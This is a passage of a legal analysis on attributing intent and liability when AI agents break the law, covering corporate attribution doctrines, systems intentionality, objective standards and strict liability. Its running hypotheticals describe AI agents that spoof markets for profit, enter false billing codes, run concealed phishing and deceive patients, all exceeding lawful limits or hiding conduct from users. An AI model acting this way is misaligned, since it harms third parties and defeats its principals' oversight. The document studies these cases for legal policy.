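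Prosecutors can still use the common law test, which requires them to identify a company's directing mind, but Parliament has since given them a simpler alternative. As HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability* explains, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made companies liable, from 26 December 2023, for economic crimes their senior managers committed. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to every criminal offence from 29 June 2026. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) calls the Act arguably the most significant in a series of laws that have made it easier to convict companies.

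Whether a person is a senior manager depends on his function, not his title. According to Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the term is likely to cover anyone who manages the whole or a substantial part of the organisation, or who plays a significant role in deciding how to run it. The company is liable only if the manager commits the offence within the actual or apparent scope of his authority. According to Mondaq, the prosecution need not show that the company authorised his conduct or even knew of it. Hargreaves' *Section 250* (2026) points out that a good compliance programme is no defence, and Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) warns that a company may be guilty even if it was the manager's victim.

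Section 250 makes it much easier to convict a large company whose head of trading decides to spoof. It does not help when nobody at the company decided to spoof, because it applies only if a senior manager has committed an offence, and a manager who lacked the required intent has not.

### Corporate culture in Australia

Australia's federal Criminal Code comes closer to locating fault in the organisation itself. If an offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, a court must attribute that state of mind to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. Prosecutors can prove authorisation or permission in the usual way, from what the board or a senior manager did. They can also prove it by showing that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance" (quoted in Bant 2025, *Rethinking Corporate Groups*),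 or that it failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance. The Code defines corporate culture as "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the company or the relevant part of it.

Under these provisions, a court could convict a company whose written rules forbid bribery but whose sales staff all know that managers expect it, even if no senior executive wanted any particular bribe. Liability for failing to maintain a culture of compliance goes further and looks more like negligence, even though the result is a finding of intent.

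The Code has no leading case on corporate culture to match *Tesco* or *New York Central*, because prosecutors have hardly used the provisions. A culture is difficult to define for a jury and expensive to prove. Parliament excluded the financial services offences in the Corporations Act, including market manipulation, when it applied the Code's general principles across federal law. And although the Code makes it easier to attribute a guilty mind to a company, it still attributes the criminal act through an employee, agent or officer, so a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that software can be one of these.

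### Systems intentionality

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, has proposed a theory called systems intentionality, which starts from a corporation's systems rather than from an individual. On this account, a corporation manifests its state of mind through the systems of conduct, policies and practices that it adopts and runs. By "manifest", Bant means that the system both reveals the intention and instantiates it. Whether conduct is intent or only evidence of it is disputed, and for corporations her theory holds that it is intent. A court can infer what was in a human being's mind from his conduct, but a corporation has no natural mind to infer, so the court can only interpret its conduct, much as it would interpret a contract.

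Bant gives the example of a cook following a recipe. Someone who creams butter and sugar, adds eggs and flour and puts the mixture in the oven evidently means to bake a cake, even if a machine does the mixing or a helper beats the eggs while thinking about something else. If the cook claims to be following a cake recipe but produces pancakes, this might be a mistake. A food processor could have broken down or a relative could have sabotaged the batter. But if the cook makes pancakes every week and never changes the method, the claim of a mistake is very hard to believe.

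Courts would apply the same reasoning to a firm, first identifying the system as it really operates, including the steps it leaves out, its default settings and how the firm responds to complaints. Every system exists to produce some coordinated conduct, so the firm has at least a general intention to engage in that conduct. Whether it also intends a particular result depends on the system's features. Courts may take the firm to know the features its system needs in order to work, because without that knowledge the system would usually work only by coincidence. If the firm claims that something went wrong, it has to prove it.

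The theory extends easily to software. Bant accepts that automated tools are not responsible agents, and writes that "code has no autonomy in decision-making". But a firm that adopts an automated system chooses its default settings and parameters, and a court can infer the firm's preferences from those choices. In many such cases, Bant thinks it is rather pointless to search for a guilty person or team behind the system. In separate work, Bant applies the theory to Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used automated income calculations to demand money from welfare recipients, many of whom did not owe it.

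Under this reasoning, a company can be liable without a guilty executive, as the case of a training company called Empower shows. Empower used recruiters to sign people up for courses that the Australian government funded through student loans. Many of the students came from disadvantaged communities, and recruiters attracted them with free laptops. The consumer regulator did not allege that any Empower officer knew of a specific instance of misconduct, and nobody produced a script telling recruiters to mislead people. Justice Jacqueline Gleeson still found Empower's system unconscionable because it paid recruiters for each enrolment, gave them practically no training and had no process to ensure that they obeyed consumer law. In her view, this showed "callous indifference" to consumer protection. Bant classes that indifference as probably a form of recklessness, which would not be enough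 for spoofing under the CFTC's interpretation.

### What the High Court of Australia decided

Bant's theory reached Australia's highest court, the High Court, in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). The case concerned Captain Cook College, which also sold online courses under the loan scheme. The college knew that recruiters sometimes enrolled people who were unsuitable or did not realise they had enrolled. To guard against this, it called new students to check on them and, before the date on which the government paid their fees, withdrew those who had never engaged with the course. In September 2015, with its market share falling, the college removed both safeguards. Until then, about half of its students had withdrawn before the payment date. Afterwards, its revenue rose steeply, while students it could not reach by telephone incurred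 debts for their fees plus a 20% loan charge.

The college argued that its conduct could not be unconscionable unless it had intended the risks to materialise. It lost in all three courts. The extracts in *Unconscionability and Accountability* (2024) show that Chief Justice Stephen Gageler and Justice Jayne Jagot dismissed the argument because they thought it depended on an incomplete account of the facts. They did not need a theory of corporate minds to reach that conclusion, so *Productivity Partners* is not a unanimous endorsement of systems intentionality.

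Citing Bant, Justice Michelle Gordon wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems, and that systems "are inherently purposive". In her view, the college had removed its safeguards knowing what they were for, so its new enrolment process showed an intention to profit at the students' expense. Justice James Edelman reached a similar result in separate reasons, using what he called "systems liability". He accepted that the college might not have *desired* the enrolment of unsuitable students, but concluded from its system that the college had chosen such enrolments as a means of maximising profit.

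The number of other judges who agreed is slightly uncertain. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, counts Justices Steward and Beech-Jones as supporting Gordon's reasoning, which would make a majority of the seven judges sympathetic to some version of the idea. Bant says only that this reading is arguable, and calls the court's endorsement necessarily partial. *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, an article in the University of Melbourne's magazine *Pursuit*, went further. Within days of the decision, it predicted consequences for virtually every kind of corporate wrongdoing, including wrongdoing through AI.

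The narrower reading is better supported. The statute prohibits unconscionable conduct in trade and does not make intent an element of the contravention, so the judges used the college's intention as one circumstance among many. The proceedings were for a civil penalty, without a jury or the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt. People at the college also understood exactly what they were doing. Blake Wills, an executive of its parent company who became the college's acting chief executive, was personally liable because he had known the essential facts since September 2015. Nobody has tested the theory in a prosecution for a crime of intent where every human involved was unaware of the facts.

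### The extended corporate mind

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, starts from the same problem. Corporate law treats a firm's misconduct as the misconduct of its employees. The worry in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019) is that if software takes over employees' decisions, firms will become increasingly immune from liability without becoming any less harmful.

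Diamantis's first solution borrows from the philosophy of mind. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and consults it whenever he wants to go somewhere. They argued that if the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, then it is part of his mind, and he believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up. In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis applies this argument to firms, which depend on their algorithms at least as heavily as Otto depends on his notebook. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* quotes his conclusion that the law must sometimes treat corporations as if they "know" what is on their servers and "intend" what their automated systems decide. A court would infer the firm's state of mind from its whole pattern of harmful conduct, whether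 a person or an algorithm produced it.

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, turns the part about knowledge into a formula. Suppose that a firm could establish some fact through a search of its records, perhaps with a language model summarising the results and a further check on the summary. The search has an expected time *T* and a total error rate ε, which combines errors in finding, summarising and checking. The firm's score for that fact is

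score = (1 − ε) / (1 + *T*/τ),

where τ is a reference time that depends on the context. If the firm could use several methods, the best one counts. A firm "knows" the fact if the score exceeds a threshold that reflects the legal standard and the stakes.

For example, suppose the reference time is one hour and each of the three error rates is 5%. If the errors are independent, the method gives a correct answer about 86% of the time. A search that takes one minute then scores about 0.84, while a flawless manual review of the same records that takes 100 hours scores 0.01. With a threshold of 0.8, a firm that uses the search would know that its trading agent cancels nearly all its large orders, but a firm that relies on the manual review would not.

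The formula has some merit, because ignorance is a poor excuse for a firm that could have found out in a minute. But it measures how easily a firm could learn a fact, not whether anyone did. That is closer to the negligence standard, which concerns what the firm ought to have known. A high score would be more useful as evidence of wilful blindness if prosecutors could also show that someone suspected the answer and decided not to run the search, though even that might not establish intent.

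### Algorithms as employees

Diamantis later noticed that a theory of corporate minds left out corporate acts, although most liability requires both. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis (2021) gives the example of Wanda Holbrook. An assembly robot crushed her to death at a Michigan car plant in 2015, and her husband sued five robotics companies. He could not simply allege that one of them had killed her, so he had to look for an earlier careless act that had led to her death.

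Diamantis starts from the reasons a corporation answers for its human employees. It controls what they do and benefits from their work, so it is in the best position to correct them. He argues that where a corporation has the same relationship with an algorithm, the algorithm's conduct should count as the corporation's. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) restates this as a definition. A firm employs an algorithm if it has substantial control over the algorithm and gets substantial benefits from it, and the firm should then be liable as if the algorithm were a human employee. Courts could keep their existing rules and would not need to make the algorithm a legal person, which Diamantis thinks unworkable, partly because an algorithm has no body to jail and no money to pay a fine.

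For crimes of intent, the two parts of this work, the labour model and the extended corporate mind, depend on each other. If a human employee spoofs, respondeat superior attributes both his act and his intent to the firm. If an "employed" algorithm does the same, the orders are attributed to the firm, but on the usual premise the algorithm has no intent to attribute. The labour model therefore works best for negligence and strict liability. For spoofing, the intent has to come from the extended corporate mind or some other theory. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), Diamantis sets out criteria for any model that would hold firms liable for algorithms, and finds that most available models fail them.

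### Does the firm understand its own system?

Both theories attribute to a firm a state of mind that no one in it had. The obvious objection is that the firm may not understand the system whose purposes it supposedly shares. Bant's presumption of knowledge suits a recipe, because a cook who didn't know the steps could produce a cake only by luck. It suits a learning agent much less well, because the agent can learn the steps in training without anyone else knowing them. Byrd's simulated trader learned to profit by spoofing in this way, so its profits were not a matter of luck. A firm that deploys a profit-seeking agent with power to place and cancel orders must know that it has done so, but it may not know how the agent makes its money.

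Bant can reply that the firm chose to deploy a system it did not understand, and that it is reasonable to make the firm explain itself. This reply becomes stronger the longer the agent keeps spoofing. On the first day, the spoofing may look like a mistake, but after two months of identical cancellations in the firm's own order records, it looks like the firm's regular practice. A firm that stops the agent promptly and changes how it trains the next one has good evidence that the spoofing was a mistake.

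The burden of proof is a more serious difficulty in the United States. A rule that a firm intends what its system does unless the firm proves a mistake looks much like the presumption that the Supreme Court rejected in *Sandstrom*. Legislators could use the rule in civil penalty cases, where the Australian courts developed it. In a criminal trial, jurors could probably be allowed, but not required, to infer intent from the system's behaviour.

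Diamantis's theory has a similar weakness. Otto wrote the addresses in his notebook himself. Clark and Chalmers mentioned his past endorsement of them as one feature of the case, though they doubted that it was essential. Nobody at the firm wrote the trading agent's strategy, endorsed it or even read it. If endorsement matters, the firm's order database is a much better candidate for part of its mind than the agent. Diamantis could answer that the law only needs to treat the agent as if it were part of the firm's mind, so the philosophy doesn't have to be true. That is a fair answer, but the argument for the theory then has to rest on its consequences, chiefly that firms would otherwise profit from automating their crimes.

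### Does intent become mere design?

Another objection is that these theories turn intent into a description of how a system works. Any system has predictable side effects. A delivery company that pays drivers by the parcel can predict some speeding, but we would not normally say it intends them to speed. If courts could find intent wherever a reasonable observer would have predicted the harm, they would revive *Smith* for corporations and no longer distinguish between intending harm and failing to prevent it.

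Bant's distinction between general and specific intention is meant to preserve that line, and Edelman's reasoning shows how it might work. Enrolling unsuitable students was one way the college made its extra money. The delivery company, by contrast, would be pleased if every parcel arrived on time at a lawful speed. Motive also matters. Justice Angus Stewart, the trial judge in *Productivity Partners*, said the situation "would have been quite different" if the college had been trying to protect students and had misjudged how to do it.

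Under the test of means and ends, the trading case depends uncomfortably on how one describes the system. The deceptive orders were clearly a means to the profit, since Byrd's agent earned far less without them. But the trading firm chose only the end, whereas the college had chosen its means when it removed the safeguards. If the firm's system is described as one for making money, it is lawful and the firm intended it, but if it is described as one for moving prices with orders that it cancels, it is criminal and nobody at the firm had that description in mind. Bant says that courts should choose the level of generality relevant to the legal issue, but for a learning agent this leaves a good deal to the judge's discretion.

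### The spoofing firm under each method

The table applies every method, whatever country it comes from, to the firm whose trader told an agent only to maximise profit. It assumes that nobody at the firm planned or suspected the spoofing.

| Method | Whose intent counts as the firm's | Result for the firm | Needs a human with the intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior | Any employee acting for the firm | Not liable | Yes |
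| Collective knowledge | Employees' knowledge, added together | At most knows of the orders; not liable | Yes, since only knowledge adds up |
| *Tesco* | The board or top officers | Not liable | Yes |
| *Meridian* | Whoever the particular rule treats as the firm | Not liable | Yes |
| Senior manager rule (UK) | A senior manager who commits the offence | Not liable | Yes |
| Corporate culture (Australia) | The organisation, through its culture | Liable only if it neglected compliance and the agent's orders count as its acts | No |
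| Systems intentionality | The firm, through the system it keeps running | Doubtful at first; stronger once the pattern repeats uncorrected | No |
| Extended corporate mind | The firm, through the agent's pattern of decisions | Probably liable from the start | No |
| Employed algorithms | No separate source of intent | Answers for the orders, but intent must come from elsewhere | Yes, unless combined with another theory |

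Under the older methods, small changes in the facts can change whether the firm is guilty. Suppose that the head of trading notices the cancellations in the second month, understands them and tells the staff to leave the agent alone because it is doing so well. A jury might find that she now intends the later orders to be placed and cancelled. If so, the firm is guilty under respondeat superior and the British senior manager rule, though perhaps not under *Tesco*, since she may not be senior enough. If a junior analyst notices and says nothing, the firm is not guilty under the senior manager rule. It might be guilty under respondeat superior, but only if his silence made him guilty too. These methods therefore give a firm an incentive to keep senior staff from looking at what the agent does.

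Bant's systems intentionality and Diamantis's extended corporate mind both remove that reward, but they treat a careful firm differently. A firm might review its agent's orders every evening, find the spoofing on the first day and shut the agent down. On Diamantis's theory, the firm may already have intended several hundred illegal orders, because the agent's decisions were the firm's own. On Bant's theory, the quick shutdown is evidence that the orders were a mistake. Bant's result is fairer to that firm and gives other firms a reason to review their agents' orders.

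## The case for objective standards and strict liability on people and firms

Bant and Diamantis keep intent as the legal test but change where a court looks for it. Ayres and Balkin think courts should mostly stop looking for intent, since today's AI agents have none, and judge the people and firms behind an agent by what they did. Other writers go further and would make some of these people and firms pay for harm even if they did nothing wrong.

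### Ascribed intent and reasonable care

Ayres and Balkin point out that the law already has two ways to deal with intentions that are hidden or missing. A court can ascribe an intention to someone, treating him as if he had it regardless of what he thought. Or it can apply an objective standard, usually that of a reasonable person.

Ayres and Balkin would use both methods for AI. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a law now requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and use an AI program would have to take reasonable care. Duties that are already at least that demanding would stay as they are, because nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. For example, a firm that manages money as a fiduciary would still owe its clients the highest standard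 of care if an AI agent did the work.

A court applying a reasonableness standard could ask whether the firm was careful in designing, testing and supervising its agent. Or it could ask whether the agent itself behaved as a reasonable person would, and hold the firm liable if it did not. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, applies the standard to the system's own behaviour. Suppose a hospital tests a prescribing agent thoroughly, and the agent still prescribes a dose that no competent doctor would. If the court judges the agent's behaviour, the hospital is liable even though it was careful, which is close to strict liability. Ayres and Balkin sometimes write as if they favoured judging the agent's behaviour, but their detailed examples are all about the care that people and companies take.

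### The argument from liberty

One objection is that the law had reasons for requiring intent. Ayres and Balkin reply that the best of those reasons is human liberty. In American law, a politician who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", which means the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court similarly required prosecutors to prove that a man charged with making threats was at least aware of the risk that others would take his words as threats. Justice Kagan explained that a ban on some speech also deters lawful speech, because people may be unsure what the law forbids or fear a mistaken verdict. A mental state requirement gives them room for error, though it lets some harmful speech go unpunished.

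An AI program does not need the leeway that intent requirements give human speakers. It exercises no political liberty, and the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter it from speaking. Ayres and Balkin conclude that the program has no interest of its own that outweighs the harm it does to others.

Ayres and Balkin apply this to a language model that invents crimes, complete with dates, when someone asks for a list of a person's crimes. It makes no sense to ask whether the model acted with actual malice. They also reject the comparison with a careless journalist, because we expect a journalist to research a story before publishing it, and a language model predicts text. They compare the model to a badly designed product. The companies that trained, fine-tuned and offered it would each owe duties that depended on their role, such as choosing training material carefully, filtering the output, testing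 the system and updating it as new problems appeared. The companies would also have to warn users when a model was especially likely to be wrong, but a warning would not excuse a careless design.

Ayres and Balkin also apply their approach to copyright. Infringement doesn't require intent, but wilful infringement can cost up to $150,000 per work, and a language model cannot act wilfully. They would focus on fair use, the defence that allows some copying without the owner's permission. An AI company could use this defence only if it had taken reasonable steps to prevent copying, such as filters that block output too close to the training material. A company that had done so would be protected even if a few outputs still copied someone's work.

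### The defendants are people

The liberty argument concerns the program, but the program is never the defendant. Ayres and Balkin themselves call human beings "the real parties in interest". A person who publishes what a language model told him has the liberty that the actual malice rule protects. Ayres and Balkin would apply ordinary defamation law to him, but they add that he must not spread material he "reasonably should know" is false. For a story about a politician, that would replace actual malice with negligence, and their argument does not justify the change.

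Developers can be deterred too. A company that has to pay for careless falsehoods about politicians may train its model to refuse all questions about political scandals, and its users would lose true information along with the false. Ayres and Balkin consider the interests of readers, but reply only that the law protects speech equally whether one thinks of speakers or readers. This overlooks how the actual malice rule also benefits readers, by letting newspapers print accusations that they believe but cannot fully prove.

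A better reply is that a company sued for negligence risks money, not its freedom, and can protect itself by taking the precautions a court would consider reasonable. This is convincing for damages, but less so as the penalty gets closer to prison.

### Autonomy and transparency

Ayres and Balkin would apply much the same standard to every AI program. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) would vary the standard according to how closely people supervise a system and how well they can understand it.

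Bathaee's main example resembles the spoofing case. A designer builds a neural network to trade shares at a profit and gives it a Twitter account as one of its data sources. It learns to place orders and rapidly withdraw some of them, and to repost news articles before and after its trades. When a share price collapses and the system makes money, investors sue the designer for manipulation. He answers truthfully that he asked only for profit and never expected it to use Twitter that way. Nobody can tell from the network whether the withdrawn orders were part of a strategy, and he can point to tens of thousands of ordinary trades. Bathaee thinks the designer will almost never be liable if the test is whether he intended the effect on prices.

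| | People can understand the system | The system is a black box |
|---|---|---|
| Close supervision | Ordinary tests of intent apply | Relying on it without understanding it is evidence about the person's intent |
| Little supervision | Liable for negligent design, testing or monitoring | The user or creator bears the risk |

The table may overstate what blind reliance proves. Wilful blindness requires suspicion, and a trader can rely on a black box without suspecting anything. Bathaee's own example is more persuasive because the trader notices that the system keeps placing and cancelling orders, suspects spoofing, and then neither monitors nor limits the system.

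Bathaee opposes applying strict liability to all AI, arguing that developers who cannot predict a system's behaviour cannot take the right precautions or buy the right insurance, and that the risk of ruinous damages would keep small companies out of the market. But these developers can still restrict the system's powers or decline to release it, which weakens the argument about prediction. Bathaee relies on that choice when making the users of unsupervised black boxes bear the risk. For autonomous systems in especially dangerous settings, which include "a highly interconnected market", Bathaee would hold the user or creator liable as an employer is for an employee, and accepts that this amounts to strict liability.

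### Criminal cases

In criminal law, it is much harder to replace intent with reasonable care. *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (Peterson and Nolette, 2025) gives two examples in which a firm told its agent to obey the law and the agent broke it. (*Scienter* means a guilty state of mind.) In the first, a struggling hospital uses an agent to bill the government and tells it to maximise receipts lawfully. After some months, the agent starts to enter false codes that increase the payments. In the second, a small trading firm forbids its agent to break securities law, but the agent spoofs because its training material includes a version of the U.S. Code from before Congress banned spoofing.

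A human who did either thing knowingly could go to prison for ten years. Peterson and Nolette think the people at the hospital and the trading firm were negligent at worst, which is not enough for a conviction. Without a guilty employee, the firms are hard to convict too.

Ayres and Balkin's presumption would not fill this gap. It would establish at most that the program intended the result, and a prosecutor would still need a rule attributing the program's intent to the firm. A jury instruction requiring jurors to presume an element of the crime would also conflict with *Sandstrom*. Ayres and Balkin list criminal law among the fields that have a problem, but neither of their applications is a criminal case.

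Legislatures could avoid the difficulty by changing the offence. Peterson and Nolette suggest requiring only negligence or gross negligence, or removing the mental element altogether. American food and drug law offers a precedent, since a responsible corporate officer can be guilty of a misdemeanour without any proof of fault. However, the Constitution limits how far legislatures can go with individuals. Peterson and Nolette cite a federal appeals court that required "some form of personal blameworthiness" for criminal sanctions such as prison. An Iowa court would allow people to be convicted of others' crimes only if they were at least negligent, the penalty was slight and the conviction carried no damaging stigma. Under that test, the hospital's billing manager might be fined but could not be imprisoned for ten years.

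In the meantime, Peterson and Nolette expect the government to rely more on civil statutes, some of which double or triple the damages. They also predict that once people are more familiar with AI agents, jurors will see what these firms did as "knowing". That may happen, but a defendant could fairly object that the jurors had changed the meaning of the statute without learning anything new about him.

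### How negligence and strict liability differ

A negligence rule makes a firm pay for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay however careful it was. In simple cases, strict liability doesn't make firms more careful than negligence does.

Suppose an AI agent steers a company's delivery drones, and a crash would cost a stranger $1 million. The company can fit a collision sensor and can also pay someone to watch the flights. The last two columns of the table show the yearly cost of precautions plus the company's expected damages, assuming courts treat the sensor alone as reasonable care.

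| Precautions | Cost | Yearly chance of a crash | Expected harm | Company's total, negligence | Company's total, strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Sensor | $20,000 | 4% | $40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Sensor and human monitor | $70,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $70,000 | $90,000 |

The sensor prevents $60,000 of expected harm for $20,000, so it is worth buying. The monitor costs another $50,000 and prevents only $20,000 of expected harm. The company buys only the sensor under either rule, because that is its cheapest option in both columns. The remaining $40,000 of expected harm falls on the people on the ground under negligence, but on the company under strict liability.

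This affects whether the company should fly drones at all. If they earn $50,000 a year before these costs, then under negligence the company makes $30,000 and keeps flying, although the service does more harm than good overall. Under strict liability it would lose $10,000, so it stops. *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* makes the general point that someone who pays for every accident has to consider how much he does something as well as how carefully. Courts deciding negligence rarely examine how much he does it. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether he should have bought a lighter car.

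Strict liability also rewards precautions that no court would have thought to require. Suppose $10,000 of research could halve the 4% risk that remains with the sensor. The research would save the company $20,000 in expected damages under strict liability but nothing under negligence, because the company has already taken the care that negligence law requires. Weil thinks this matters a great deal for advanced AI, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe and a negligence rule would require only well-established practices.

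Finally, negligence works only if victims can prove it. If they could show that the sensor was missing in 15% of cases, a company without one would expect to pay $15,000 a year, which is less than the sensor costs. Calling the AI system a product, as Ayres and Balkin do, may not help victims much. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that "strict" products liability in America has drifted towards negligence in design cases, where the victim has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

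### Liability without fault

Weil would therefore have courts or legislatures apply strict liability to the training and deployment of unpredictable, hard-to-control AI systems. The law already applies it to activities that it considers abnormally dangerous. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Even an owner who built a good fence has to pay if the tiger bites off a neighbour's hand.

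In another of Weil's examples, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this so well that a careful user would not find out. The victims can't blame the user, and they may be unable to identify anything the developer should have done differently. Weil would make the developer pay if the agent's conduct would have been a tort had a human done it, and if neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended or could have foreseen that conduct.

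But some torts require a mental state, so a court may have to decide what the agent intended before it can find that the agent did anything wrong. Under a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, if jurors would infer a mental state from a human's conduct, they should presume the same of an AI system that acts similarly, unless the developer rebuts the presumption. This kind of strict liability therefore removes the need to prove that the developer was at fault, but the court may still have to consider the agent's intent.

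In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for American states that avoids this problem by basing liability only on the harm. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) declares developing and releasing the most powerful models an abnormally dangerous activity. Companies that used more than about 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run would be liable "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent" if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths could be added up from unrelated accidents over twelve months. It would be no defence that the model had acted autonomously, unexpectedly or with some intent of its own.

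The bill exempts deployers and users unless they are affiliated with the developer, though they would remain liable under other laws. The Future of Life Institute argues that developers now use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms that cannot test or fix the model. That is a good reason to hold developers liable, but a weaker reason to exempt everyone else. A deployer that gives a model dangerous powers may be better able to prevent the harm than the company that trained it, yet the bill would impose no additional liability on the deployer for failing to do so.

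### Risks too large to insure

Strict liability gives too little incentive to take care when the harm is larger than the defendant can pay, and it can then produce less care than negligence. A drone company with only $300,000 to lose would expect to pay $30,000 a year in damages without the sensor and $12,000 with it. The company would not buy the sensor, because it would cost $20,000 and save only $18,000. Under negligence the company would buy it, because having the sensor would end its liability and save the full $30,000.

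AI developers are much richer, but the harm could be much greater. A system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer, and if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. In AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said that insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. He therefore proposes that courts make developers pay for the largest risks in advance, by awarding punitive damages in cases of smaller harm.

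Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and recruits patients by deceiving and coercing them. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion on average, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, so that the developer pays for the whole risk.

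*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*).

*N* is the expected harm from uninsurable risks, here $2 billion. *CP* is the plaintiff's loss, and *CT* is the total ordinary, payable harm that one should have expected from the system. *EP* measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halved the chance of the injury would also halve the chance of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would reduce the chance of catastrophe by only 10%. *EA* is the average of this measure over all payable harms. The last fraction gives developers less reason to prevent only the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged.

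The figure of $20 million assumes that the trial was certain to hurt about this many people. If there was instead only a one in ten chance that it would hurt anyone, *CT* is $1 million and each patient should receive $200 million. The hundred patients would then receive $20 billion in total, twice what Weil says insurers will cover, so the method can run into the same problem it is meant to solve.

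It also depends on estimates of *N*, about which experts disagree enormously. Weil replies that any policy for reducing the risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. Another obstacle is that present law generally requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages. Weil also admits that the method works badly if small accidents are unlikely to come before a large one. To address several of these problems, he proposes compulsory insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a system until an insurer had agreed to cover it.

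Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have health insurance. If strict liability makes AI companies insure against the same injuries, the public pays for coverage twice, the second time through higher prices. Even if strict liability made AI safer, the people it is supposed to protect could end up worse off. This objection is serious for ordinary injuries but much weaker for trading losses, which health insurance doesn't cover, and for catastrophes that no insurer could pay for.

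### Wrongs that depend on intent

Some wrongs, most clearly attempts, are difficult to define by harm or carelessness alone. Someone who sends a bank forged accounts to get a loan has committed a crime even if the bank spots the forgery and loses nothing. If an AI agent did this and failed, there would be no harm to compensate. A legislature could penalise the firm for deploying an agent without adequate tests, but the offence would be the same whether or not the agent had tried to defraud a bank.

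In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law that burdens one race more than another is unconstitutional only if the government intended to discriminate. Bathaee would relax this requirement for autonomous AI and ask whether the government was negligent in training, testing or deploying the system. Negligence seems a fair description if nobody wanted the unequal result. But an official might choose a system *because* he expects it to reject people of one race, and a court that asked only about reasonable care would treat him the same as an official who carelessly failed to test the system. Objective standards should therefore add to the law of intent for human beings, not replace it.

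Spoofing is harder still, because the conduct is lawful without the intent. Traders routinely lose money to one another, so a firm can't be strictly liable for every loss its agent causes. Presuming that an agent intends whatever is foreseeable doesn't help either. As Coscia pointed out, other high-frequency traders also cancel nearly all their orders, so the presumption would treat every honest high-frequency agent as a spoofer.

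Defenders of objective standards can reply that legislatures can describe the forbidden conduct without mentioning intent. The CFTC already interprets the ban on "violating" bids this way. A new rule might forbid automated systems to place large, rarely filled orders on one side of the market while their small orders fill on the other. Such a rule would have covered Coscia's trading. It would also catch some honest traders, and an agent that learns by trial and error might find a profitable pattern just outside the rule.

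### The trading agent

On this approach, nobody in the running example is guilty of spoofing, but the firm and perhaps the developer should have to pay. A negligence claim against the firm looks strong because the firm gave an agent the power to place and cancel orders, told it only to make money, and did not check for weeks how it was doing so. The developer could have used something like Byrd's detector, but may object that the agent would then have made much less money. Most of the lost profit would have come at other traders' expense, though, so a court that weighs the costs and benefits for everyone should not count that part as a cost of the precaution.

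Ordinary damages might still be too low to deter the firm. If the agent takes $1 million from other traders, and they discover it only one time in four, the firm pays $250,000 on average and keeps the rest. Punitive damages traditionally deal with this kind of case, as *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* notes, but they usually require malice or recklessness, and the firm probably showed neither. A statute that multiplied the damages would be a more reliable deterrent.

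The careful firm that reviews its orders every evening and stops the agent on the first day would owe nothing under negligence, and could keep that day's profits unless some other rule made it return them. It would have to pay under strict liability for spoofing. Bathaee would probably make it pay too, because the firm let a black box trade in an interconnected market. The Future of Life Institute's bill would almost certainly not apply, because the bill exempts deployers and the losses are far too small.

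Any of these results would probably need new legislation, at least for spoofing, which now requires intent. Ayres and Balkin cite a 2023 Senate bill that would have removed the intent requirement for securities law violations involving AI and made people liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violations. If Congress adopted the same rule for futures and defined spoofing by the pattern of orders, the case would depend on how the firm had tested its agent and whether anyone had read the order logs.

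## The case for treating an agent's conduct as intentional and attributing it to a principal

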